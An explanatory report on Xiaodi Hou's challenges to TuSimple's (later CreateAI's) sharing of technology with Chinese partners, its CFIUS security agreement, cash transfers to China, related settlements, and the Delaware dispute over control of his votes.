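# Xiaodi Hou's challenges to TuSimple's transfer of technology and money to China

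## TuSimple's security agreement and the technology shared with China

TuSimple was a San Diego company that developed self-driving systems for long-haul trucks. Xiaodi Hou, a computer scientist with a doctorate from the California Institute of Technology, founded it in 2015 with the entrepreneur Mo Chen. The board dismissed Hou as chief executive in October 2022, but he remained one of the two people with the most votes in the company. In 2024, he went to court and spoke out publicly to stop TuSimple's remaining cash from going to China under Chen's control. The US government had worried well before then that the company's technology would go to China, and in February 2022 TuSimple had signed a security agreement meant to prevent that.

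*Post-Trial Memorandum Opinion* (Fioravanti, 2025), written after Delaware's Court of Chancery tried a later dispute between the founders, describes Chinese investment in TuSimple from the start. Sina, a Chinese media company led by Charles Chao, had financed Hou's previous venture, an online advertising firm. When that money ran out, a Sina executive introduced Hou to Chen, and Sina became TuSimple's first outside investor through an affiliate called Sun Dream. Hou ran research as chief technology officer, while Chen handled strategy and fundraising as chief executive. Cheng Lu replaced Chen in September 2020, and from that month Chao and Sina's finance chief, Bonnie Zhang, sat on TuSimple's board. TuSimple listed on Nasdaq in April 2021, raised more than $1 billion and reached a market value of $8.5 billion.

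Hou replaced Lu as chief executive in March 2022 and lost the post at the end of October. Within two weeks, he and Chen had used their combined votes to remove the other directors. In the winter of 2023–24, TuSimple closed its US operations, left Nasdaq and, as Heavy Duty Trucking reported, prepared to auction its autonomous trucks. It announced a move into animation and AI-generated content in August 2024 and renamed itself CreateAI that December. According to CreateAI's *Annual Report* (2026), it now makes video games and animation, employs about 210 people and has its principal place of business in Beijing. It still owns autonomous-driving technology and data, which it intends to keep making money from.

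### The agreement, term by term

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of government agencies, chaired by the Treasury, that reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. It can clear a deal, attach conditions to it or recommend that the president block it. It can also review past investments that nobody reported to it, and Morgan Lewis' *CFIUS extends reach on non-notified deals* uses TuSimple as an early example. On 1 March 2021, weeks before the listing, the committee asked TuSimple to file a notice about Sun Dream's holdings, which began with a share purchase in 2017. In Bloomberg News' *TuSimple Agrees to US Oversight, Concluding Probe*, Jim Mullen, the company's legal chief, said the formal investigation began a few months after the listing. It ended on 18 February 2022, when TuSimple signed the security agreement.

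Under the agreement, Chao and Zhang would leave the board when their terms ended that year, Sun Dream would not nominate replacements, and Sina could keep its stake but not increase it. FreightWaves' *US takes limited oversight of TuSimple as foreign investment probe ends* reports that Sun Dream held 20% of the company at the time of the listing and had sold about $270 million of its shares. CreateAI's 2026 report, relying on a filing from February 2022, still lists Sun Dream as the largest holder of its Class A shares, which carry one vote each, with 11.3% of the class.

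TuSimple also promised to limit access to certain data and adopt a technology control plan. Mullen said these measures would keep some information, including the trucks' source code and algorithms, from the company's division in China. He said the US division was not sharing code or algorithms with the China team anyway, because that team worked mostly on automating trucks in ports. The committee had still been worried about American-developed technology reaching the China team.

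The agreement also required TuSimple to appoint a security officer and a security director. The security director would chair a new government security committee of the board, and the company would meet periodically with the agencies monitoring the agreement and report to them. Air Freight News reported that Reed Werner, an independent director, headed the committee from April 2022. From that spring Hou was chief executive, chairman and a member of the committee, which made him one of the directors responsible for ensuring that TuSimple complied with the agreement. He was the only member of any board committee who did not count as independent.

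Lu, in his last days as chief executive, told FreightWaves that the outcome was a "clean bill of health". That was a generous description, since the government had let the company continue on the condition that its directors police it. The restrictions on Sina were also narrower than they might appear, because they covered only board nominations and shareholdings, and people can influence a company without either. Fioravanti found that, despite the agreement, Chao, Zhang and a third Sina executive remained closely involved in TuSimple's governance in the autumn of 2022, and that Chen coordinated closely with them.

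### Who can enforce it

The Treasury and the Department of Defense monitor the agreement on behalf of CFIUS. They can open an investigation, notify the company of a penalty and settle. In 2023, the maximum fine ranged from $250,000 to the value of the transaction, according to The China Project's *Self-driving trucks with Chinese ties face a long road ahead* (2023). CFIUS imposed no fines in 2025, even where it found that companies had not complied, according to the law firm Fenwick's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*.

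Shareholders are not parties to the security agreement, which is between TuSimple, some related companies and the government. None of the shareholder suits that CreateAI lists in its 2026 report sought to enforce it, so whether a court would let a shareholder sue on it directly is untested in TuSimple's case. Those suits instead alleged misleading statements, breaches of duty by directors and, in one federal case, the passing of trade secrets to a company of Chen's. While Hou ran the company, he could act on the agreement through the security committee. Once he was only a shareholder, he could complain to the agencies, but he had to find other grounds for a lawsuit.

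### The work for Hydron

The company in the trade-secrets case was Hydron, a hydrogen-truck maker founded by Chen and backed by Sina. By June 2022 Hou, then TuSimple's chief executive, knew that Hydron also had ambitions in self-driving. Bloomberg Law's *Saga of Chinese Trucking Firm Exposes US National Security Gaps* (2025) reports that Chao showed him a marketing video that month, at a San Diego steakhouse, of an autonomous Hydron truck crossing a desert. Also in June, TuSimple's audit committee, the directors who oversee its accounts and its dealings with insiders, began to investigate possible transactions between TuSimple and Hydron.

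The first results came out on 31 October 2022, the day TuSimple announced Hou's dismissal. In a securities filing, TuSimple (2022) disclosed that its employees had spent paid hours in 2021 doing work for Hydron. It valued those hours at less than $300,000. Nobody had brought the arrangement to the audit committee, although the company's code of conduct required it because Chen was involved with both companies. In 2021, Hou was chief technology officer, Chen was executive chairman and Lu was chief executive.

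The second disclosure, in a passage of the filing that exechange (2022) reprinted, bears more directly on the security agreement. During 2022, while considering Hydron as a possible manufacturer of its trucks, TuSimple shared confidential information with Hydron and Hydron's partners. It did so before any non-disclosure agreement was in place and without telling either the audit committee or the government security committee. The company did not know whether Hydron had passed the information on, and could not put a value on it. It said the information was unrelated to the patents and intangible assets on its balance sheet. The information could still have been valuable, because American accounting rules make companies treat most of the technology they develop themselves as an expense, so valuable code may never appear on a balance sheet.

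TuSimple gave a fuller defence in February 2023, just after The Wall Street Journal reported that at least one member agency of CFIUS wanted an espionage investigation of Hou, Chen and Lu. FreightWaves' *TuSimple denies report of push for espionage investigation* recorded the company's denial. In TechNode's *TuSimple says founders not facing spying charges over ties with Chinese companies* (2023), TuSimple spokeswoman Megan Strader said that the company had always followed standard industry practice in sharing information with Hydron, so that Hydron could not replicate its technology. Her statement does not explain why the security committee had to learn of the sharing from an investigation, though it makes a reasonable point about what a truck manufacturer needs to know. No criminal case is on record against Chen or Lu. CreateAI reported in March 2026 that neither had been indicted in the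 past ten years, and that it had no information about its large outside shareholders, who include Hou.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, opened its own inquiry in December 2022. Its staff examined whether the work for Hydron was an undisclosed deal with an insider and whether TuSimple had sent intellectual property to China in breach of the security agreement. More than three years later, CreateAI had nothing further to report on the inquiry.

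### Why the board dismissed Hou

The board tied the dismissal to the Hydron investigation without accusing Hou of running the transfers. In a filing of 7 November 2022, which Fioravanti quotes, TuSimple cited concerns about his "lack of candor and transparency with the Board". FreightWaves' *TuSimple details reasons for firing CEO in SEC filing* reported that the independent directors said they had lost confidence in his judgement and ability to lead, and that Hou had not told the audit committee about the Hydron dealings. The board removed him from the government security committee at the same time.

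Hou has emphasized that TuSimple's October filing described his termination as "without cause". The phrase is a term from his severance contract, under which a termination without cause entitled him to a payment if he also left the board and gave up any claims against the company. The directors could use the term and still have reasons for dismissing him, which they went on to give.

### The data sent to Foton

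The Wall Street Journal published another, more serious account of sharing in May 2025, which other outlets then retold. TuSimple engineers had reportedly begun sending material to Foton, a truck maker owned by the Chinese state company BAIC, within about a week of the signing in February 2022. *EV Startup Promised To Cut China Ties*, from the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation, lists detailed US test data, design plans and hardware schematics, and quotes an engineer telling colleagues in a chat that Foton "wants a lot of details". Senator Josh Hawley, who asked the Justice Department to investigate in *Hawley Letter to AG Bondi on Export Violations* (Hawley, 2025), understood the reporting to mean that source code was shared as well.

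In EVMagz's retelling, the sharing went on for up to six months and stopped at TuSimple's deadline for complying with the agreement. CFIUS later reviewed the sharing and found no formal breach, probably because of the timing. TuSimple had promised to build barriers between its American operations and its Chinese staff and partners, and it had about half a year to do so. If the restrictions took effect only at the deadline, an engineer who sent schematics to Foton that spring did not breach the agreement.

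That finding concerns only the agreement and leaves open whether any of the material needed a licence under US export law. It also reflects poorly on the agreement's design, since a grace period intended for an orderly separation gave a Chinese partner six months to ask for whatever it still wanted. TuSimple, meanwhile, had told the public in February that the government saw no unresolved security concerns.

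Lu was chief executive for the first two weeks after the signing, and Hou held the job from 3 March. If the sharing lasted the full six months, more than five of them fell in Hou's term. This does not show that he ordered the transfers or knew about them, and engineers at a company of TuSimple's size could have dealt with a partner without the chief executive reading the messages. But Hou was also the company's senior technical figure, and the security committee existed to control this kind of exchange.

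### The settlement with CFIUS

The violation that the agencies did formally allege concerned TuSimple's board, not engineers. When Hou and Chen removed the four independent directors on 10 November 2022, the security director went with them, and the government security committee had no members left. TuSimple refilled the posts over the following weeks. By January 2023 all three of its new independent directors sat on the committee, chaired by Michael Mosier, a former acting head of the Treasury's financial-crimes unit (TuSimple, 2023). The Treasury and the Department of Defense still investigated, and sent the company a notice of penalty alleging that the removals had violated the agreement.

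They also investigated whether TuSimple had passed "Covered IP", the intellectual property that the agreement restricts, to third parties. CreateAI does not name these third parties. The inquiry did not lead to a notice of penalty.

Both matters ended on 17 May 2024. TuSimple admitted no violation but agreed to pay $6 million, plus $2.5 million if it failed to obtain a required certification concerning the transfer of Covered IP. It had the certification by the end of that year, so it did not owe the additional $2.5 million. Self Drive News' *TuSimple reaches agreement on CFIUS investigation* reprinted a statement in which Lu, chief executive again since the change of board, said the company was pleased to put the matters behind it.

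CreateAI says the penalty notice concerned the directors, but that the $6 million payment also closed the intellectual-property inquiry. That does not quite support EVMagz's description of the payment as a fine for violations unrelated to the sharing of technology. The settlement did not clear anyone in the inquiry. The only breach the government formally alleged was an act of Hou and Chen as shareholders, though the company paid the $6 million.

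In November 2023, after Hou had left, TuSimple shipped Nvidia A100 chips to its Australian subsidiary. The chips are used to train AI systems, and US rules bar their export to China. A trade-law firm had confirmed that the shipment needed no licence, relying on TuSimple's assurance that the chips were for its own use in Australia. US customs officers seized the chips and rejected the company's petition in February 2025. TuSimple appealed that April. The seizure physically stopped the chips, which no part of the security agreement was designed to do, but it does not establish where they would have ended up.

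### Hou's account of these events

Hou gave his version under oath in the *Verified Complaint* (2024) that opened his Delaware case, filed by the two White Marble entities that hold his shares. He alleged that in late 2021 CFIUS investigated suspected self-dealing between TuSimple, which Chen chaired, and Chen's company Hydron. The security agreement followed, to address the self-dealing concerns and Sina's influence, and Chen stepped down under pressure. Hou says he then "briefly" took over.

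The record does not support Hou's account that Hydron was the reason the government stepped in. The committee's request of March 2021, made months before the investigation that Hou describes, concerned Sun Dream's holdings. CreateAI traces the agreement to risks that CFIUS saw in two 2017 acquisitions, through which the company had indirectly acquired the assets of TuSimple LLC. Fioravanti concluded that the agreement sought to insulate the board from Sina, and the terms that TuSimple announced refer to Sina's people and stake but not to Hydron. Officials may well have asked about Hydron during the formal investigation, which was under way in late 2021 and looked at the company's ties to China in general, but Mullen would not discuss its details. Hou's account is also convenient for him, because it traces the government's involvement to Chen rather than to Sina, which had been backing Hou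 since before TuSimple existed.

Hou has issued general denials about his own conduct. The day after his dismissal took effect, he wrote on LinkedIn that he fundamentally denied any suggestion of wrongdoing, had been completely transparent and had cooperated with the board. In the complaint, he called the board's decision a surprise because he did not believe he had done anything wrongful in connection with Chen's suspected self-dealing. He apparently wanted to say more at the time, since one of his lawyers told Chen's in November 2022 that Hou hoped to issue a public statement about Hydron. Chen's side replied that company matters came first. In the LinkedIn post and the complaint, Hou was responding to the Hydron allegations before the Journal reported on Foton, so neither covers what he knew about the data that went to Foton while he was in charge.

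## Hou's attempts to stop money moving to China

The security agreement covered technology and Sina's influence. The terms TuSimple announced did not limit how it could use its cash, which by 2024 was most of what the company had left. Hou wanted the money kept in the United States or paid out to shareholders before Chen could spend it on animation and video games in China. A federal judge had previously restricted some of the money in a lawsuit in which Hou was a defendant.

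### The federal order of January 2024

Norman and Judith Wilhoite, two TuSimple shareholders from Hawaii, filed that lawsuit in California on 22 December 2023. It was a derivative suit, so they sued on TuSimple's behalf and any recovery would go to the company. They accused Hou, Chen, Lu, Chao and Hydron of misappropriating TuSimple's trade secrets for Hydron's benefit. According to Courthouse News Service, they argued that the defendants were quickly auctioning TuSimple's US assets to put the proceeds, and more trade secrets, out of reach of US courts.

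On 23 January 2024, Judge Roger Benitez granted a temporary restraining order, a short-term ban that lasts until the court can hear the matter fully. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order and for Expedited Discovery* (2024) relies on inference. Hydron had announced that it was "autonomous ready" twenty months after its founding, while TuSimple had spent more than seven years on its technology, and TuSimple employees had worked for Hydron in 2021. TuSimple answered that nobody had shown any misappropriation and that Hydron made trucks that could run anyone's software. Benitez did not decide who was right, because at that stage the plaintiffs, the Wilhoites, only had to raise serious questions. He also accepted that they would have no legal recourse if TuSimple sold its US assets and sent the proceeds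 abroad.

For 45 days, Benitez barred the defendants from passing trade secrets to Hydron or to anyone outside the country, including TuSimple's own Chinese businesses. The order also barred them from sending abroad the proceeds from sales of TuSimple's assets. Its wording covered money from the auctions more clearly than the cash TuSimple already held. Benitez also ordered the defendants not to violate the security agreement, although the Wilhoites, the shareholders who sought the order, had sued over trade secrets and not the agreement.

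The restrictions lasted longer than the 45 days. According to the plaintiffs' law firm, BLB&G, Benitez modified them after further briefing. Hou's lawyers say the restrictions expired on 15 September 2024, and that the Wilhoites' lawyers let them lapse because they believed an amended Cooperation Agreement between TuSimple and Chen would stop improper transfers.

It is less clear what happened in a separate case that investors had brought over TuSimple's public statements. In the *Memorandum in Support of Dr. Xiaodi Hou's Application for Temporary Restraining Order* (Azar, Liu and Wells, 2024), Hou's lawyers wrote in one place that a June 2024 declaration by Lu helped to lift an injunction in that case, and in another that the plaintiff withdrew a request for a restraining order. Lu had told the court that TuSimple needed money in China to commercialise its self-driving technology. Hou says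 Lu did not disclose that the company had laid off most of the engineers working on that technology and had begun moving into games.

### The move into games

Hou later wrote that he had been raising concerns with the board since February 2024. That month, TuSimple told the SEC that it would stop filing reports. It withdrew the notice in April and reinstated it in August. According to Hou's lawyers, the company filed no quarterly accounts in between and refused his requests for its balance sheet and records of transfers.

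At the end of July, the board received an anonymous letter alleging that management had shifted resources from trucks to animation without proper disclosure, that insiders stood to benefit and that assets were going to China for non-business purposes. On 14 August, TuSimple announced that its directors had unanimously approved the new business, starting with a film and a game based on the Chinese science-fiction series *The Three-Body Problem*. Hou infers from the timing that the directors rushed their approval to cover for Chen. But TuSimple could hardly have negotiated the partnership in two weeks, so the plan must have been well advanced before the letter came. This rebuts the charge of haste but makes the lack of earlier disclosure look worse. After a review by outside lawyers, the audit committee concluded that the letter's concerns were unfounded.

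Chen answered questions about the new business at a press conference in China on 18 September. He said that its main company, Beijing BearBear Factory, belonged on paper to two TuSimple executives. He also said that he owned another company, Shui Mo Xia Dao, and that it had used TuSimple's address. Azar, Liu and Wells presented these remarks as admissions that TuSimple's money was going to companies that insiders personally owned.

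There is an ordinary explanation for BearBear. China restricts foreign control of online-game companies, so CreateAI works through companies that local nominees own on paper but it controls by contract. Its accounts include one called Beijing Xiong Xiong Dream Factory, which is apparently BearBear, since *xiong* means "bear". This explanation does not cover Chen's own company, Shui Mo Xia Dao. The accounts disclose about $80,000 in consulting fees in 2025 to a director of Chinese Ink Painting Xia Dao, a name close to a translation of Shui Mo Xia Dao. That sum is very small compared with the diversion Hou alleged, although auditors depend partly on managers to tell them which companies are connected to insiders.

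### The $150 million capital increase

On 8 November 2024, Chinese media reported that a TuSimple subsidiary in Beijing had raised its registered capital from 180 million to 530 million yuan, an increase of about $50 million. Hou then found that a second subsidiary had raised its capital by about $100 million on the same day, the day before the irrevocable proxy that let Chen cast Hou's votes expired. On 11 November, Hou asked Benitez to bring back a version of the January order.

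Registered capital is the amount that a Chinese company's owners have committed to put into it. They can register an increase before paying it in, so the filings showed that TuSimple was making it possible to put a large part of its remaining money into China, but not that $150 million had left the United States. Hou's lawyers called the increases "preparatory steps" and admitted that he did not know whether any money had moved. Transport Topics' *Ex-TuSimple CEO Hou Seeks to Liquidate Company's Assets* nevertheless reported him as saying that $150 million had been transferred. CreateAI's later accounts do not show whether it was, because they combine the cash of the parent and its subsidiaries, and a transfer from San Diego to Beijing would not change the total.

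Hou also estimated that more than $12 million a month was already going to Chinese companies, when 200 employees should cost about $1 million a month. His first figure is plausible. CreateAI's operations outside the United States lost $115.5 million before tax in 2024, or $9.6 million a month, though the loss doesn't show how much money was transferred. His second figure looks too low, because CreateAI spent $34.6 million on staff in 2025, or nearly $2.9 million a month, and had about 210 employees in March 2026.

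Most of the application concerned cash. Hou asked Benitez to block or reverse any transfers linked to the capital increases and to limit other transfers to the normal costs of developing self-driving technology. He also asked for a ban on self-interested deals in games and animation. He asked the judge to stop Chen's side from sending technology to China in violation of the security agreement, but his lawyers gave no example of a recent transfer. They instead presented evidence that TuSimple was abandoning the technology. It had lost its chief technology officer and the heads of most of its engineering teams, closed its Shanghai test site and cut its staff in China from 700 to fewer than 200.

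Hou also disputed TuSimple's statement that its existing data-handling systems gave it a strong foundation for making games. He argued that driving software turns a truck's sensor readings into a safe decision, while generative software creates new images, and that the two need different data. The two fields overlap more than this suggests, since developers of self-driving vehicles also use generative models to simulate traffic. Hou also said that nearly all of TuSimple's AI engineers had left before June 2024, which is a harder point to answer.

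His lawyers acknowledged that it was unusual for a defendant in a derivative suit to ask for such an order. They argued that sending the company's money to China would undermine the settlement then under negotiation. The hearing was scheduled for 9 December, but no ruling is on record. A week later, Hou listed his progress in court in an open letter to shareholders and mentioned only his Delaware case.

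### The demand for liquidation

Hou opened the Delaware case on 22 November to establish that he controlled his own votes. Three days later, in a letter to the board that appears in Fleet News Daily's *TuSimple Co-Founder and Largest Investor Sends Letter to the Board of Directors* (2024), he demanded that TuSimple liquidate and divide all the proceeds equally among its shares. He said he would be giving up the extra votes attached to his Class B shares. He would have lost little by this, since Class B shares carry no larger claim on the company's money and votes in a dissolved company are worth nothing.

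Hou's letter was about cash and conflicts of interest. He did not allege in it that self-driving technology was going to China, and the only intellectual property he discussed was the rights to *The Three-Body Problem*. He said Sina controlled those rights through a pledge of 60% of the stock in the company behind them. If so, TuSimple was spending shareholders' money on a project that benefited Sina, one of its largest investors. CreateAI does not list the partnership among its related-party transactions.

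Hou demanded TuSimple's liquidation in the open letter of 16 December, which Guthrie (2024) reprinted in full in *TuSimple co-founder demands immediate and full liquidation of company by stockholders*. He wrote that liquidation could return $1.93 a share "or more". That is $450 million divided by about 232.6 million shares, before subtracting debts and the costs of closing down.

CreateAI's accounts for the end of 2024, which Hou did not have, suggest a lower figure. The company then held about $540 million in cash and short-term investments, but $174 million of it was in escrow for a legal settlement. Its net assets were $371.7 million, or $1.60 a share, which would have been about $1.45 if all outstanding stock awards had become shares. Winding up the company would have reduced these amounts further.

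Even so, the market price was far lower. On 22 November 2024, TuSimple revised an award of 8.66 million shares to Lu at a cost of about $2.0 million, which implies a share price of roughly $0.23. At that price the company was worth about $54 million, a small fraction of its cash. The shares were no longer listed on Nasdaq, which would have discouraged some buyers, but such a wide gap between the company's market value and its cash suggests investors did not expect to get the money back.

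TuSimple told Transport Topics that the courts would address Hou's claims, along with factual inaccuracies in his letter. It said that liquidation would not get shareholders the most value, and would probably protect Hou and Bot Auto, his new self-driving truck company, from further litigation. TuSimple had sued Bot Auto over trade secrets that October. Lu repeated the company's position on 17 December.

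The remark about litigation had some merit. Hou planned to remove every director except Albert Schultz, whose seat the security agreement required, and then liquidate the company. His replacement directors would have decided whether to keep suing his new company. Delaware law lets a dissolved company continue its lawsuits, so they could have pursued the case, but Hou had a personal interest in who made that decision. This is a reason to distrust his plan for the board, but it does not make the shares worth more under Chen.

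### The Delaware limit on transfers

Hou obtained one limit on TuSimple's cash transfers to China when Fioravanti, the judge in the Delaware case, issued a status quo order on 13 December 2024. Such an order restricts what a company can do while a court decides who controls it. TuSimple had to give 10 business days' written notice before sending more than $15 million a month to its operations in mainland China, according to Transport Topics' *Court to Rule on TuSimple Governance, Cash Pile Fate in Q1* (2024).

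Hou told shareholders that he had secured the order "after intense negotiations". According to CreateAI, it substantially followed the company's own proposal, and the terms on cash support that claim. They required TuSimple to notify Hou of transfers above a threshold but did not forbid any transfer. The threshold was higher than the $12 million a month that Hou had complained about, so TuSimple could have continued at that rate without telling him. The order was more useful against a single large payment, such as one to fund the $150 million capital increase, because Hou would have had two weeks to go back to court.

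By Hou's account, the limit ran through the first quarter of 2025. He had expected a trial by then, but it took place in mid-May. The investment fund Camac had brought its own derivative suit against Chen and other directors in February. On 11 April, it asked the Delaware court to stop CreateAI from sending more than $1 million a month abroad, but the court refused on 28 April. No later court limit on the company's transfers is on record.

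### The settlement Hou opposed

Hou did not join the settlement that ended the Wilhoites' suit. On 17 December 2024, the other parties agreed to settle that suit, along with Delaware derivative suits over Hydron and the removal of TuSimple's directors, for $42.5 million. They signed the *Stipulation of Settlement* (2024) the next day. Nobody admitted liability. GuruFocus' *Summary Notice of Pendency and Proposed Settlement of Shareholder Derivative Actions* (2025) says the money would go into escrow and then, after legal fees, expenses and taxes, to the company. CreateAI expects to receive about $30 million. The settlement also credited the suits with the amended Cooperation Agreement with Chen and confirmed that a confidentiality agreement between TuSimple and Hydron was binding.

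Hou had attacked the governance terms in his November application. The amended agreement called for three independent directors, but he counted at most two. He also argued that the terms had not prevented the move into games or the capital increases. A derivative settlement pays the company, so the money would go to the same managers, including Chen, whom Hou accused of misusing its money.

Camac also objected. Both objectors had interests of their own, since Hou was a defendant and Camac was pursuing a separate suit against some of the same people. Camac had also reported its stake only in May 2024, long after the work for Hydron. Benitez approved the settlement despite their objections on 23 July 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Final Judgment and Order of Dismissal with Prejudice* (2025) ended the suit and barred the plaintiffs from bringing the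 same claims again. Hou appealed in August and filed his opening brief in March 2026. The company had until 1 May to respond, and it cannot count on the $30 million while the appeal is open.

A separate settlement of $189 million went directly to investors who had bought TuSimple shares after the 2021 listing. They had accused the company, Hou, Chen, Lu and others of misleading them about Hydron, the sharing of technology and the safety of TuSimple's trucks. The parties settled in August 2024 without admitting wrongdoing, and the court approved the deal that December. Insurance covered $15 million, and TuSimple paid the other $174 million, which was more than the capital increase that had alarmed Hou.

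### CreateAI's cash since 2024

In November 2025, the board declared a payment of $0.55 a share to all shareholders, totaling $132.8 million. CreateAI (2025) said that returning the capital was in shareholders' best interests and left it able to carry out its long-term strategy. The shares were trading at $0.41, according to AllMind AI's *CreateAI declares special cash dividend of $0.55 per share* (2025), so the payment exceeded the company's market value. The payment came to about $14 million on the roughly 25.4 million shares that CreateAI attributes to Hou.

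After that payment and the $174 million for the investor settlement, CreateAI ended 2025 with $142.8 million in cash and short-term investments. Its net assets were $157.6 million, or about $0.65 a share. It had $96,000 in revenue that year and lost $88.2 million. Most of its spending is now outside the United States, where operations accounted for $77.4 million of the loss before tax, about $6.4 million a month. Excluding the investor settlement, the company's operations used about $83 million in cash in 2025. At that rate, its reserves would last until roughly September 2027.

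CreateAI's game contracts could make its cash run out sooner. In November 2025, it agreed to pay about $76.5 million for work on *The Three-Body Problem* and *Heroes of Jin Yong*, a martial-arts game. It had paid $23 million before it renegotiated the payment terms, and in March 2026 it expected to get that $23 million back by the end of the month. It also paid a $17.1 million upfront fee in January under another development agreement. YCharts' *CreateAI Holdings, Inc. (TSPH)* listed the shares at $0.25 on 29 May 2026, valuing the company at about $60 million, well under half of the cash and investments it had reported for the end of 2025.

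## The Delaware case over who controls Hou's votes

Hou needed to elect a different board to keep TuSimple's money out of China or have it paid out to shareholders, but he had signed his votes over to Chen in November 2022. Two years later, he sued in Delaware through White Marble to get them back.

### How the votes add up

For its annual meeting in December 2024, CreateAI counted 208.6 million Class A shares and 24 million Class B shares. Class A shares carry one vote each and Class B shares carry ten, for a total of 448.6 million votes. The two founders each own half of the Class B shares.

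| | Class A shares | Class B shares | Votes | Share of votes | Share of equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou | 13.4 million | 12 million | 133.4 million | 29.7% | 10.9% |
| Chen | 6.4 million | 12 million | 126.4 million | 28.2% | 7.9% |
| Everyone else | 188.8 million | none | 188.8 million | 42.1% | 81.2% |

If Chen can use Hou's votes, he therefore controls 57.9% of the total, enough to elect every director, although he owns less than a twelfth of the company. If he cannot, neither founder has a majority, and each would need about half of the other shareholders' votes to get one. Chen would probably start ahead, since Sun Dream's stake adds another 5.5% if it has not changed since 2022.

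Holding more than half of all votes is most useful between annual meetings, when it lets shareholders remove directors by signing a written consent. Hou and Chen did this in 2022, and Hou hoped to do it again in 2024, this time against Chen.

### The plan to remove the board

Fioravanti found that Chen was unhappy with Hou's leadership by September 2022 and looked into selling his own shares. The company's insider-trading policy prevented a sale because Chen knew about the Hydron investigation, which was not public. In late October the independent directors pressed Hou to resign, and on 30 October they told him to resign that day or be dismissed the next.

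Chen, Chao, Zhang and Yunli Liu, the Sina executive who had introduced the founders to each other, did not want Hou to resign. They persuaded him to let the board dismiss him and then to help them remove the board. On 31 October, Yunli Liu told Chen that Hou had agreed to wait for the dismissal, give up the chief executive's job and work with Chen and Chao to overthrow the board when the time came. That account is hard to reconcile with Hou's later sworn statement that the dismissal surprised him.

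Despite the security agreement, Sina's executives spent the next ten days planning by text message how to replace the board. Zhang pointed out that the security director did not have to be independent if CFIUS agreed. When Hou's lawyers suggested a limit on issuing new shares, Chao replied that this depended on Hou giving up his votes. Chen was also paying Hou's legal fees until 20 November, when Yunli Liu told him to stop. Neither side explored those payments at trial.

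Hou wanted to remove the directors who had dismissed him and to return as chief technology officer once the company's internal investigation ended. The Sina group wanted control of the board and an exemption from Nasdaq's rules on independent directors. According to White Marble, Chen's side told Hou that all the votes had to be in Chen's name for TuSimple to get the benefits of a controlled company, and that the arrangement would last only two years.

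On the evening of 8 November, Yunli Liu told Hou that he had to sign the next day. Hou hesitated because he did not know the details, but agreed once he heard that the existing board would be removed. He texted his home address to Cheng Lu, who was to become chief executive again, and added that even if he were arrested it would be "only a couple of days". That night a courier left Hong Kong with copies that Chen had already signed.

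### The signing and the video

Chen's law firm, Gunderson Dettmer, emailed drafts of the irrevocable proxy and the voting agreement to Hou's lawyers at Quinn Emanuel at 2:04 a.m. on 9 November. Hou asked for the terms at 3:21, and Quinn forwarded them. In these drafts, both agreements ended only if White Marble and Chen agreed in writing.

Later that morning, Lu arrived at Hou's house in San Diego with Alice Lu, a Gunderson lawyer, who texted her colleagues updates throughout. Hou objected that the proxy was supposed to last two years. Yunli Liu confirmed this by phone and texted Lu, "two years for that one". Hou's wife, Amanda Song, called Quinn to go over the voting agreement. At 1:13 p.m., Alice Lu reported that Hou was signing.

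Hou then recorded a video in which he identified the irrevocable proxy by its title and said he understood that it would expire on 9 November 2024. Lu agreed, and also agreed that the board resolution should appoint Hou chief technology officer, on condition that the internal investigation had finished. Hou did not mention the voting agreement, which he had just signed. Gunderson later added the two-year limit to the proxy but left the voting agreement as it was, and the resolution never provided for Hou's return.

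White Marble alleged that the visitors turned up without notice, stood within three feet of Hou and refused to wait for his lawyers, whom he could not reach. But Hou had sent Lu his address the night before, and text messages show that Quinn was on the phone during the visit. The complaint that Hou was rushed is stronger, because Chen's signed copies were on their way to California before Hou's lawyers had seen a draft. The lawyers then had about eleven hours, most of them overnight, to review documents that decided who would control the company.

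The removal of the independent directors on 10 November left Hou as the only director. He appointed Chen and Lu, and the new board made Chen executive chairman. TuSimple (2022) announced that Lu was returning as chief executive, replacing Ersin Yumer, who had held the post for ten days. A week later, Caixin's *Former TuSimple Chairman Retakes the Wheel After Leadership Reshuffle* (2022) reported that Chen had taken control because Hou gave him voting shares, but Hou had given him only the votes and kept the shares. Jim Mullen, by then TuSimple's former legal chief, wrote in a message to Lu: "So now Founder in Beijing who founded Hydron has full controlling shares."

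Hou stayed on as a director until March 2023. Chen never made him chief technology officer.

### What the two documents provide

The *Voting Agreement* (2022) between Chen and the White Marble entities covers the same shares as White Marble's *Irrevocable Proxy and Power of Attorney*, but it gives Chen different powers and terminates differently.

| | Irrevocable proxy | Voting agreement |
|---|---|---|
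| What Chen may do | Cast Hou's votes himself | Tell Hou how to vote |
| When it ends | 9 November 2024, or earlier if both sides agree in writing | Only when both sides agree |
| Terms found only in this document | Rules on transferring the shares | A right to ask a court to make Hou comply |

The difference matters little as long as Hou votes as Chen instructs. If he voted against those instructions, Chen would have to go to court, and a JP Morgan banker warned Song in January 2023 that it might then be too late to reverse the vote.

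### One bargain or two

White Marble sued on 22 November 2024. It asked the court to declare that Chen's rights had expired on 9 November and to postpone the annual meeting of 20 December. The proposals for that meeting included a staggered board, under which only some directors stand for election each year, so opponents need longer to win control. The court let the meeting go ahead, but the status quo order that set the notice rule for cash transfers also barred anyone from voting the disputed shares outside the meeting until the court had ruled. TuSimple took no side between the founders, and White Marble dropped it from the suit in January 2025. After a two-day trial in May, Fioravanti ruled for Chen on 31 October 2025.

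Hou's main argument was that he and Chen had made a single two-year agreement, recorded in two documents. His best evidence was an SEC filing Chen made on 15 November 2022, six days after the signing. In it, Chen described the two documents as one "Proxy Voting Arrangement" that would last until the two-year anniversary of the proxy or an earlier written agreement to end both documents. Chen had no dispute with Hou at the time, so the filing is fairly good evidence of what he thought he had agreed to.

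Fioravanti was not persuaded. Chen had made the filing after the contract was signed, attached both documents and referred readers to their full text. TuSimple's own filing the next day gave the two documents different end dates. Delaware law also bars outside evidence from changing the meaning of a clear contract, and Fioravanti found the termination clause short and clear. Chen had said at the September 2024 press conference that Hou's proxy was designed to last two years, but Fioravanti took this to be about the proxy alone.

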